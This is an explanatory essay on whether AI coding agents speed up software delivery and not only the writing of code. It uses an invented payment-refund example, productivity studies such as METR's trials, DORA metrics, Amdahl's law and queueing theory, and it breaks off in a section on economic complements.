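# How AI coding agents change the speed of writing software and the speed of running it

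## How a code change reaches users, and what is meant by speed

An AI coding agent is a system, built on a large language model, that edits files, runs commands and tests, and revises its own work to complete a programming task. Several companies released such agents from early 2025 on. Earlier tools only suggested the next few lines while a person typed. Agents write code much faster than people do, but the organisations using them do not necessarily deliver working software faster, because writing code is only one of several stages. People first have to decide what a change should do. Once the code is written, they test it, combine it with other people's changes, review it, release it to users gradually and keep it running.

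"Speed" here covers two things that can change independently. Development speed is how fast people and their tools write and propose changes. Operational speed is how fast proposed changes become dependable parts of a running system, and how fast somebody repairs that system when it fails. Following a single change from start to finish helps show where each applies.

### One change, 100 hours

Suppose a company that handles card payments for online shops already lets them refund a whole payment. It now wants to let them refund part of one, for example when a customer buys three shirts and returns one. This example and its figures are invented. The change takes 100 working hours, or about two and a half weeks, from the first request until every shop has the feature. That total includes time spent waiting.

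| Stage | Hours | The stage ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | the team agrees what the change must do |
| Writing | 30 | the developer proposes the finished code |
| Tests and integration | 10 | the automatic checks pass |
| Review | 20 | a colleague approves and the code joins the shared version |
| Rollout | 25 | every shop's refunds run through the new code |

Specifying a change mostly means debating what the software should do. For refunds, developers must decide whether a shop may make several partial refunds on one payment (presumably yes, provided the total never exceeds what the customer paid), who bears the card fee, and what happens to a leftover penny when the customer paid in another currency. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a usual routine in which developers open an "issue" on a collaboration platform such as GitHub,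 discuss the requirements there, and assign the work to someone once they agree.

That developer then writes the code on a branch, a separate copy of the project where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The 30 hours include much besides typing, such as finding the existing refund code and working out what else depends on it. From time to time, the developer groups related edits into a commit, a recorded change that can be reversed, and adds a short description. When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes the change for review before it joins the main branch, the shared version from which the company makes its releases.

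The pull request starts continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change as developers propose and merge it. One test might refund £10 of a £100 payment, then try to refund another £95, and fail unless the service refuses the second refund. Integrating the changes matters as much as testing them, because two changes that each work alone can break in combination. While one developer was adding partial refunds, for example, another may have changed how the service calculates fees. Ten hours allow time for a failure or two, a fix and another run.

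Next a colleague reads the code, asks for revisions and eventually approves it, whereupon somebody merges it into the main branch. Much of the 20 hours is the pull request sitting in a queue behind the colleague's own work. (In practice testing and review overlap. The example lays them end to end so that the hours add up.)

Release and deployment are different steps, though many people use the words loosely. A release, as Demirer and colleagues use the term, is a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of changes. For a program that users install themselves, the developer's part ends when they publish the package. A payment service runs on machines that its own company controls, so a new version has no effect until those machines run it. Installing it on those machines is a deployment, and the live system that serves real customers is called production. Careful companies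 deploy by staged rollout, starting with a small share of users or machines (the canary) and widening the share only if measurements stay healthy. Most of the 25 hours are spent waiting for enough real refunds to pass through the canary to judge the new version.

The measurements come from monitoring. The service logs how many refunds fail, how long each one takes and whether the day's totals agree with the bank's, and an alarm goes off when a figure leaves its normal range. Monitoring has no row in the table because it never finishes. Repair has none because the 100 hours cover only a change in which nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the company has an incident, a failure in a running system that people must respond to. They may roll back, returning the system to its earlier version, or write a hotfix, a small, urgent code change that they must also test and deploy.

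### What a rollback leaves behind

A payment service is a distributed system, meaning its software is spread over many machines that communicate over a network and can fail separately. The part that receives the shop's request runs on one group of machines and the ledger runs on another, while other companies run the card network and the customer's bank.

When systems can fail separately, they cause problems that a program on one computer rarely meets. Suppose the service tells the card network to refund £20 and gets no reply within ten seconds. The instruction may have been lost, the card network may have paid but its reply was lost, or the card network may be slow and will pay in a minute. The missing reply looks the same in all three cases. If the service sends the instruction again, the customer may receive £40, and if it gives up, the customer may receive nothing. The standard defence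 is to attach a unique number to each refund, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. If a programmer forgets the number, or writes code that generates a new one on every attempt, the code will probably still pass every test on a laptop, where replies always arrive.

Staged rollout adds its own difficulty because the old and new versions run side by side for hours. Suppose the new version stores a list of partial refunds where the old one expects a single amount. After a rollback, the old code has to work with records it cannot read.

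Even a smooth rollback restores only the software. A developer can remove a commit from the codebase and get the earlier code back exactly, but that does not recover the surplus £20 in a customer's account. Recovering the money takes a new transaction in the other direction, which may fail if the customer has closed the account, and a letter of apology. The same is true of any software that acts outside its own memory. Reinstalling last week's version does not delete 50,000 mistaken text messages from people's phones, or repair a shelf that a warehouse vehicle hit because of a faulty update.

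Copying a new program onto every machine might take minutes, but the rollout takes 25 hours because a fault that reaches one shop in a hundred leaves far fewer wrong payments to track down than one that reaches them all.

### Measuring the stages after the pull request

In the example, 45 of the 100 hours come before the pull request and 55 come after it. Development speed concerns the first 45 hours, or only the 30 hours of writing if the specification is taken as given. Operational speed concerns the other 55 hours, plus any time spent on repairs.

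For the second group the software industry has a common set of measures, from a research programme named DORA. It grew out of a survey that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim worked on in 2013. The name stood for DevOps Research and Assessment, DevOps being the practice of bringing the people who write software and the people who run it into one team, though DORA (2025) has since dropped the long form. The programme has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, as Kim recounts in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA now uses five measures, which Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines in much these terms:

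- Lead time is the time from committing a change to having it run in production.
- Deployment frequency is the number of deployments in a given period, or the time between them.
- Recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from a deployment that fails and requires immediate intervention.
- Change failure rate is the share of deployments that require such intervention, usually a rollback or a hotfix.
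- Rework rate is the share of deployments that nobody planned and that happen because of an incident in production.

DORA groups the first three as throughput and the last two as instability.

Lead time starts at the commit, so it leaves out the time spent writing code before then. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) makes this point to argue against reading gains in writing time as gains in delivery. If the developer of the partial-refund feature makes one commit after finishing the code, the lead time is 55 hours, and it would still be 55 hours if an agent had written the same code in one hour. If the developer instead commits on the first afternoon, the clock starts nearly 30 hours sooner, and the longer lead time makes the work look slower.

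The ratios need similar care. Suppose a team deploys 20 times in a month. Two of those deployments break something at once, so the change failure rate is 10%. Three are unplanned repairs, so the rework rate is 15%. Without the repairs, the team would have deployed only 17 times, which shows that having more to fix can raise deployment frequency. Alenezi notes that a ratio can also improve merely because its denominator grew. Two failures in 40 deployments make a rate of 5%, half the earlier figure, though the shops experience the same number of failures.

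The definition of recovery time changed in 2023, which matters when comparing older figures with newer ones. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the measure previously covered every kind of outage, including those unrelated to a code change, such as a power failure at a data centre. DORA then narrowed it to failures caused by a change. Operational speed as defined above is wider, since a fault that stops shops from issuing refunds affects them whatever its cause. DORA also asks about reliability, meaning whether a service stays available, quick and correct under load, but Harvey treats that as part of operational performance, not delivery. Reliability is not the fifth measure, although DORA's 2021 report called it that.

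Harvey also advises teams to apply the measures to one application at a time. An average over a payment service and a phone app doesn't accurately describe either one. Turning a measure into a target is also known to make it unreliable, since a team told to deploy daily can meet the target by splitting its work into meaningless pieces.

Google, which runs DORA, sells coding agents, so it has an interest in DORA's findings about AI. The annual survey has also stopped, at least for now. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that DORA announced in September 2026 that it would run no survey that year. Circei's company, Waydev, sells engineering measurement and so stands to gain from the gap. In Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, the journalist Jennifer Riggins also says that Google decided to stop the annual survey. Despite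 that title, neither source reports that the research programme itself is closing. DORA's newest survey answers date from June and July 2025, when autonomous agents had only just appeared.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into autocomplete, "sync" agents and "async" agents. Interactive and autonomous are plainer words for the last two.

Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. GitHub launched the first widely adopted tool of this kind, Copilot, in June 2022. Autocomplete uses the surrounding code and comments to propose a continuation, which the developer accepts or ignores. For the partial refund, it might suggest the lines that add up earlier refunds once the developer types a suitable name for them. It does not look for other files that need changing or run tests, and people still do every step after the code is written.

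With an interactive agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, the developer describes what a change should do, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer no longer types the code but still has to watch the agent work, approve or reject its edits, and take responsibility for integrating them.

Autonomous agents remove that requirement as well. With the version of Copilot that GitHub introduced in May 2025, a developer assigns an issue to the agent as they would to a colleague. Working on a rented cloud machine, the agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and records its commits in a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification and can review the work, ask for revisions or merge it. A developer who uses an interactive agent has at least seen the code go by before proposing it, but an autonomous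 agent's code may well go unread until review begins. Reading that used to happen during the 30 hours of writing then moves into the 20 hours of review.

The last two generations overlap. Codex and Claude Code work in either mode, and Demirer and colleagues distinguish the modes by the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

They also distinguish two ways a tool can help at a given stage. It can augment a person, who still does the work but gets more done, or it can partly automate the stage, producing output that has no value until a person checks it, so the speed of checking limits the speed of the stage. In their scheme, autocomplete augments the writing of lines and helps with no other stage. Interactive agents partly automate the writing and give some help with commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents can produce everything up to and including the pull request,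 but none of the three kinds of tool helps with the release.

That last entry describes coding tools and is not a limit on AI in general. Alenezi separates AI-generated code, which is a property of a change, from agentic AI, which is a property of whoever or whatever carries out a step. A coding agent falls under both headings. An agent that repairs a failed build, diagnoses an incident or triggers a rollback may never write a line of the product, but it affects the hours that a coding agent does not. An organisation can adopt either kind without the other, and a survey that asks only whether a team "uses AI" does not distinguish between them.

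All three generations of tools are clearly meant to shorten the 30 hours of writing, and agents that run tests themselves may also save some of the 10 hours that follow. The tools' descriptions give little indication of how they affect the other 60 hours, which go to specification, review and rollout. Which of the 100 hours do agents actually shorten, and do they lengthen any of the others?

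## How much faster agents make the writing of code

A coding tool should help most with the 30 hours of writing in the refund example, and researchers have studied that stage closely. Their best evidence comes from randomised experiments, which use chance to decide who may use a tool, or on which tasks. This means a difference in the results can't come from keener programmers adopting the tool first.

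### Experiments with autocomplete

In a well-known early experiment, Peng and colleagues gave developers one small task, writing a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, give two reasons not to expect the same speedup in ordinary work. The developers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, and the language model's training data probably included many basic web servers.

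Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American firm. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, gives their pooled result as 26.08% more completed tasks for developers with an AI assistant. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites separate figures from Cui and colleagues of 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of the improvement, and senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing measurable.

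These results are out of date because they mostly concern autocomplete. They also measure output, which rises when developers split the same work into smaller pull requests.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided that problem by fixing the tasks before timing them. For METR's trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best available between February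 and June 2025.

The trial measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

AI increased the time these developers took on tasks by an estimated 19%, after adjusting for how hard each task looked in advance. The time included any corrections that a reviewer asked for, so it covers a little more than the first draft.

The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%. After doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

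Sixteen people is a small sample, and these developers were unusual. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Such developers already know where the relevant code is and what depends on it, so an agent's ability to search the project helps them less. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. They don't claim that the result holds for other developers or later tools.

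Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that ten developers in the same trial had tasks both with and without AI, and that their finished changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was available. This matters for every study that counts output, because counting lines in this trial would have shown a gain even though the work took longer with AI.

### Why METR changed the design

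In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
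|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI may have made no difference. But the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of those who did join held back certain tasks in case they were assigned to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", meaning tasks that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation.

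Time was also hard to measure, because developers who start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait can't easily say how many hours the first task took. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall time saving at about 6%, and at 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. The higher figures depend on assumptions chosen to favour AI.

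METR considered several other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments that randomly assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. It has since piloted a design in which everyone has AI and works on a fixed task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

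This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, because nobody has to give up AI. However, it only measures one model against another. The 1.8 can't simply be multiplied by the earlier results to get a gain over working by hand, since the task, the people and the measure all differ. Making a script faster also gives an agent a clear number to improve, unlike adding partial refunds to a payment service.

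### What happens over months

Timing a task can't show whether the code makes later tasks harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed whole GitHub projects before and after their developers adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025.

He and colleagues couldn't randomly choose which projects used Cursor, so they built a comparison group. Projects that use Cursor often store a configuration file for it, and the first commit that touches this file gives an approximate date of adoption. They found 806 such projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's public bookmarks), which screens out most toy projects. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely any project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and six months of data on contributors, pull requests, issues and so on. The six-month history let them distinguish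 a growing project from a shrinking one of the same size. For each adopter, they picked the three projects with the closest estimated likelihood that had the same main programming language but never adopted Cursor. Some projects matched several adopters, so the comparison group contained 1,380 projects.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project added 10,000 lines a month before Cursor and 15,000 afterwards, while its matches went from 10,000 to 12,000. The estimated effect is 3,000 lines a month, because the project would probably have grown by 2,000 anyway. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor, which nobody can check directly. He and colleagues did check the months before adoption and found no significant difference in trend.

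Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month. The gain disappeared after two months and averaged 28.6% over the whole period. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but the average rise of 2.6% is too small to tell from zero. The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%, and a standard score for how hard code is to understand worsened by 41.6%.

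Much of the rise in warnings is due to there being more code, but adopters' code was about 9% more complex even after He and colleagues adjusted for project size.

The worse code may have used up part of the gain. He and colleagues found that projects with more complexity and more warnings went on to add fewer lines. But by their estimate, complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel the whole benefit of Cursor, and neither rose nearly that much. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, and so presumably still using it.

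The typical project in the sample was small, with a median of three contributors, and the comparison projects may have been using other AI tools. Cursor's agent mode became the default only in February 2025, so part of the data predates agents as people now use them. The more recent *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company offered them Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and unlike the gain in the Cursor study, this one did not fade over the four months.

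Microsoft sells Copilot, which is a reason for some caution about the 24% gain. Engineers also chose whether to try Copilot's agent, and those who already opened two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had opened none. The result therefore depends on how well the study adjusted for such differences. On the other hand, all of these engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including an earlier agent mode, so the 24% is a gain on top of older AI tools. It would presumably be larger compared with using no AI tools.

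### Felt speed and measured speed

Most claims about coding agents rest on what their users report, but the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

Such gaps arise partly because people can mean two things by "faster". Suppose an agent cuts the refund developer's 30 hours of writing to 20, and the developer spends the ten hours saved on a dashboard that shows refunds by country, which would have taken 40 hours by hand. The developer has done 70 hours' worth of work in 30 and may honestly report being 2.3 times as fast. On the work already planned, the speed-up is 1.5 times. If the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the refund feature, the 30 hours have produced only 1.1 times as much value as the refund feature alone.

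METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Even these lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public output from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample was also not representative, as only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed replied.

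Self-reports can also change sharply from year to year. The share of developers who say AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in the 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

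The tools improved over that year, so a real fall of this size would be strange unless people spent the time saved correcting the tools' output, as some may have. People's sense of how long the work would take without the tools may also have shifted. Someone who hasn't written a test by hand for a year won't clearly remember how long it takes, so work that felt fast in 2025 may feel normal in 2026.

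Measured times can also be inaccurate, as METR found when developers began running several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents for an hour, a timer that counts the full hour toward each task will record three hours instead of one.

### How much agent-written code people keep

Time spent producing agent code that developers throw away is wasted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agent-written code developers keep, using logs that open-source developers chose to publish. In an early release of the data, with about 6,000 sessions, 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. In the current release, with almost 18,000 sessions, the figure is 59%, or 65% excluding code that the agent itself rewrote along the way. Most of the loss is code that developers decided not to commit.

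In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Developers kept 65% of the agent's output in these sessions, compared with 56% when person and agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues caution that this may only mean the developers checked the code less carefully. Vibe coding was slower, taking a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 for joint work. Neither figure includes time the developer spent away from the session. Vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.8 times as many security warnings per committed line as code that people wrote themselves.

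These developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so the percentages may not hold for other developers or agents. A commit is also weak evidence that the code is good. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of open-source projects about changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems. All the changes had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of them, according to METR's *Notes*.

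### The share of new code that AI writes

Company announcements usually give the share of new code that comes from AI instead. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, collects several of these figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave an older figure of 20% to 30% for some projects in April 2025. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no code written by a person. Google and Microsoft sell AI coding tools, so they have an incentive to quote high numbers.

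Even an exact share is a poor measure of speed. A company where AI writes 75% of the lines could be producing four times as much code as before, if people still type as many lines as they did. Or it could be producing the same amount, with people typing a quarter of what they used to and perhaps spending the time they save on instructing the agent and reading its work.

Output per person is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa suggests discounting that figure. If AI makes code about 1.8 times as long for the same functionality, a rough central estimate from METR's first trial, the eightfold rise becomes about 4.4 times. Some of the remaining increase will be code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other,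 which nobody would have built by hand.

Longer code can't explain the whole increase, though. By the end of 2025, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then more than tripled in six months. Kwa thinks most of that later rise is real.

### The size of the gain in late 2026

Nobody has run a randomised experiment that compares the agents of late 2026 with no AI, and METR's experience makes it unclear whether enough developers would take part in one. Any estimate of how much faster these agents make the writing of code is therefore a judgement.

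For a developer who uses agents every day, a plausible range for the writing itself is 1.5 to 3 times as fast. The top of the range is the median of what people report, which probably overstates the gain. The bottom is a good deal more than METR measured in late 2025, but that trial missed many of the tasks that AI helps most, and METR's pilot shows how much difference a newer model can make. Microsoft's 24% is lower because it counts merged pull requests, which depend on much besides writing, and because its engineers were already using AI. (Demirer and colleagues estimate a cumulative 180% rise in commits among developers who move on to autonomous agents, but a commit can be any size.)

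Individuals can fall well outside that range. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work. The gains are probably largest on new projects, throwaway tools and unfamiliar code, and smallest for people like those in METR's first trial, who were changing a large, exacting codebase they knew well. The older finding that junior developers gain most comes from studies of autocomplete and may no longer hold, since the people with the most experience of AI tools reported larger gains in METR's survey.

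It is fairly safe to say that agents now speed up writing code for most developers who use them regularly, but the size of the speedup is uncertain by at least a factor of two. The refund developer's 30 hours of writing would fall to somewhere between 10 and 20.

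## Why a faster step speeds up the whole by less

If agents cut the refund developer's 30 hours of writing to between 10 and 20, the whole change takes 80 to 90 hours instead of 100. Even if the writing is three times as fast, the shops get their feature at most 1.25 times as fast, mostly because the other 70 hours stay the same. Two further effects can make the result worse. Developers who write faster send more changes to reviewers, and those changes queue for review. And a company with far more code but no more time to review and test it can't turn most of that code into software people use. Each effect has its own formula and assumptions, and some of those assumptions fail once people reorganise their work.

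### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 worked out how much a machine gains from extra processors when only part of a computation can run on several at once. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, give his law in this form:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. In the refund example, p is 0.3. If an agent makes the writing five times faster, the speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.06), or 1.32, and the change takes 76 hours. If writing took no time, the change would still take 70 hours, a speedup of 1.43.

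Each further speedup in writing code saves less time than the one before. Going from five times faster to ten times faster saves only three more hours, while cutting the 20 hours of review by a quarter would save five. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect at Microsoft, with only modest gains from start to finish even if coding becomes ten times as productive.

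Amdahl's law also limits how much a company can gain by running several agents at once. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent; in another, ten formed a chain in which each needed the one before; and in a third, 16 depended on one another. Extra agents helped most with the independent tasks and hardly at all with the interdependent ones, as the law predicts. Even on the independent tasks, the teams usually fell short of the speedup that the formula allows, which is a ceiling that leaves out the time that coordination takes.

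The formula gives how much sooner a fixed job ends. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper that models human effort in AI-assisted work with the same form as Amdahl's law, mentions the alternative of keeping the time fixed and doing more work. Gustafson's law covers that case with the formula (1 − p) + p × s. With p at 0.3 and writing five times faster, the team gets 2.2 times as much done in its 100 hours, but only if the other 70 hours are enough to handle a change with five times as much code. Specification might take little extra time, since a team can settle the rules for a larger feature in one meeting, but review usually takes longer because somebody has to read the extra code.

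People who build coding agents for a living seem to spend the time they save on more attempts. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) concludes from their accounts that faster implementation speeds up each attempt but does not shorten development. One of them said, "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was."

### How much of the time goes into coding

The speedup predicted by Amdahl's law depends heavily on p, and published values of p range from about 11% to more than 60%. Two of these values are quoted particularly often.

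A report that Adam Resnick wrote for the market research firm IDC put the share of time developers spend coding at only 16%, up from 15% the year before, according to *Developers spend most of their time not coding*. Danshyna (2025), in *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding*, gives the survey question and the answers. IDC asked developers what percentage of a typical month they spent on each of eight tasks. Application development got 16%, writing requirements and tests 14%, security 13%, and the other five between 10% and 12% each. The eight shares add up to 100%, though the list has no entry for meetings, debugging or reviewing a colleague's code. An even split would give each task 12.5%, so the 16% probably reflects the choice of tasks on the list as much as how developers spend their time.

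The other common figure, 25% to 35%, comes from Bain & Company (2025), a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI. It is the share of the time from first idea to product launch that goes to writing *and testing* code. Bain took it from surveys of teams that make online software, in organisations with roughly 2,000 to 20,000 developers. People sometimes misquote it as the share of a developer's week.

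A share of a developer's week can help to estimate how much more one person could get done. To estimate how much sooner a change reaches users, p in Amdahl's law has to be a share of elapsed time. The two shares differ because a developer's week includes meetings unrelated to partial refunds and leaves out the hours that the refund code spends in a queue. Of the common figures, only Bain's is a share of elapsed time. The share in the refund example, with 30 hours of writing and ten of tests and integration, is slightly above Bain's range.

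Most studies of how developers spend their week find that coding, narrowly defined, takes up little of it. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about 16 activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, just behind communication and meetings at 12%, and developers wanted it to take 20%. Only 8% of those invited replied, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push at the time. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that Software.com, which tracks developers' activity, found a median of 52 minutes of coding a day, also about 11%. Lake (2024), in *Amazon says developers spend 'just one hour per day' on actual coding*, reports a similar figure from Amazon, but Danshyna points out that Amazon offered no evidence for it and was advertising its own agent.

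Broader definitions of coding give much larger shares of developers' time. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* puts writing or improving code at 32% of the week (Sonar sells tools that check code). *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which collects such studies, cites a share above 60% when coding includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does).

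| Source | What counts as coding | Share (p) | Speedup if it is five times faster | Speedup if it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Coding, as one of 16 activities | 11% | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| IDC, in Danshyna | Application development, as one of eight | 16% | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Bain & Company | Writing and testing, from idea to launch | 25–35% | 1.25–1.39 | 1.33–1.54 |
| Sonar | Writing or improving code | 32% | 1.34 | 1.47 |
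| *Knowledge Activation* | Coding with debugging and refactoring | 60% | 1.92 | 2.50 |

The narrow definitions are probably too narrow for agents, which do much more than type. *Evolving with AI* (2026) cites an older study in which programmers spent 70% of their time in Pharo, a programming environment, understanding code. An agent can take over some of that reading, so its p is larger than the share of time a person spends producing lines. The 11% figure suits autocomplete and doesn't show that agents can hardly matter.

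### Queues

*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools* uses Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints rather than Amdahl's law. Under Goldratt's theory, speeding up any step other than the slowest does not increase the output of the whole. On Bain's figures, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 14% to 21% when coding becomes twice as fast, while Goldratt's theory gives none if reviewers are already fully occupied. Both can be right, because Amdahl's law concerns how long one change takes when no other changes are in the way, and Goldratt's theory concerns how many changes are finished each week.

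Queueing theory connects the two quantities. Little's law, its best-known result, holds for nearly any queue that isn't growing without end:

average number of changes in review = arrivals per day × average days each change spends there

To find the number of days as well, one has to assume something about how the queue behaves. For the simplest standard queue, the average time a change spends waiting for review and being reviewed is:

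W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a team can review ten changes a day and seven arrive. Each change spends a third of a day in review on average, so by Little's law about 2.3 changes are in review at any time. If agents raise arrivals by 36%, to 9.5 a day, the average time in review grows sixfold, to two days, and the average number of changes in review rises to 19. At seven changes a day, the reviewers are free 30% of the time, so they can clear the backlog from a busy morning by the afternoon. At 9.5, they are free only 5% of the time, and a busy morning can delay everybody's work for a week.

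In eight-hour days, the extra wait is about 13 hours, which would use up more than half of the 24 hours that a fivefold speedup in writing saves. At 9.8 arrivals a day, the average time in review is five days, and the refund would reach the shops later than it did before the company had any agents. Amdahl's law can't account for this delay, because under it a faster step always helps a little.

The formula for W depends on assumptions that real teams only roughly meet:

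- Changes arrive at random, independently of each other. Agents that finish a batch of work overnight break this assumption and lengthen the wait.
- Review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly as long as every other, the time spent waiting in line would halve.
- One reviewer, or a team that works like one, takes the changes in order and at a constant average pace.
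- Arrivals stay below capacity. At 10.5 a day the formula breaks down, because the queue simply grows by half a change a day for as long as nobody intervenes.

The results are also long-run averages. A queue this close to capacity takes months to build up to its average, so a team may notice few problems in the first few weeks after adopting agents.

Changes that come back add to the reviewers' work. If reviewers send one in five back for another round, 7.6 new changes a day produce 9.5 arrivals. *Modeling impact of LLMs on Developer Experience* (lethain, 2024) describes a spreadsheet model in which, in each round, 25% of finished tickets turn out to have a fault and return to the start as new work. Tripling the rates at which developers started and tested tickets barely changed the number they finished, but lowering the share of faults to 10% raised it. The figures are invented, and lethain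 admits to leaving some mistakes in the spreadsheet. The model is also harsh, because an old ticket is as likely to fail as a new one. If agents write code faster but with more faults, some of the extra speed goes into repairing the faults.

### Complements

Economists ask how much more a company produces when it has much more of one input and no more of the others. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, like car bodies and engines, the scarcer input limits output.

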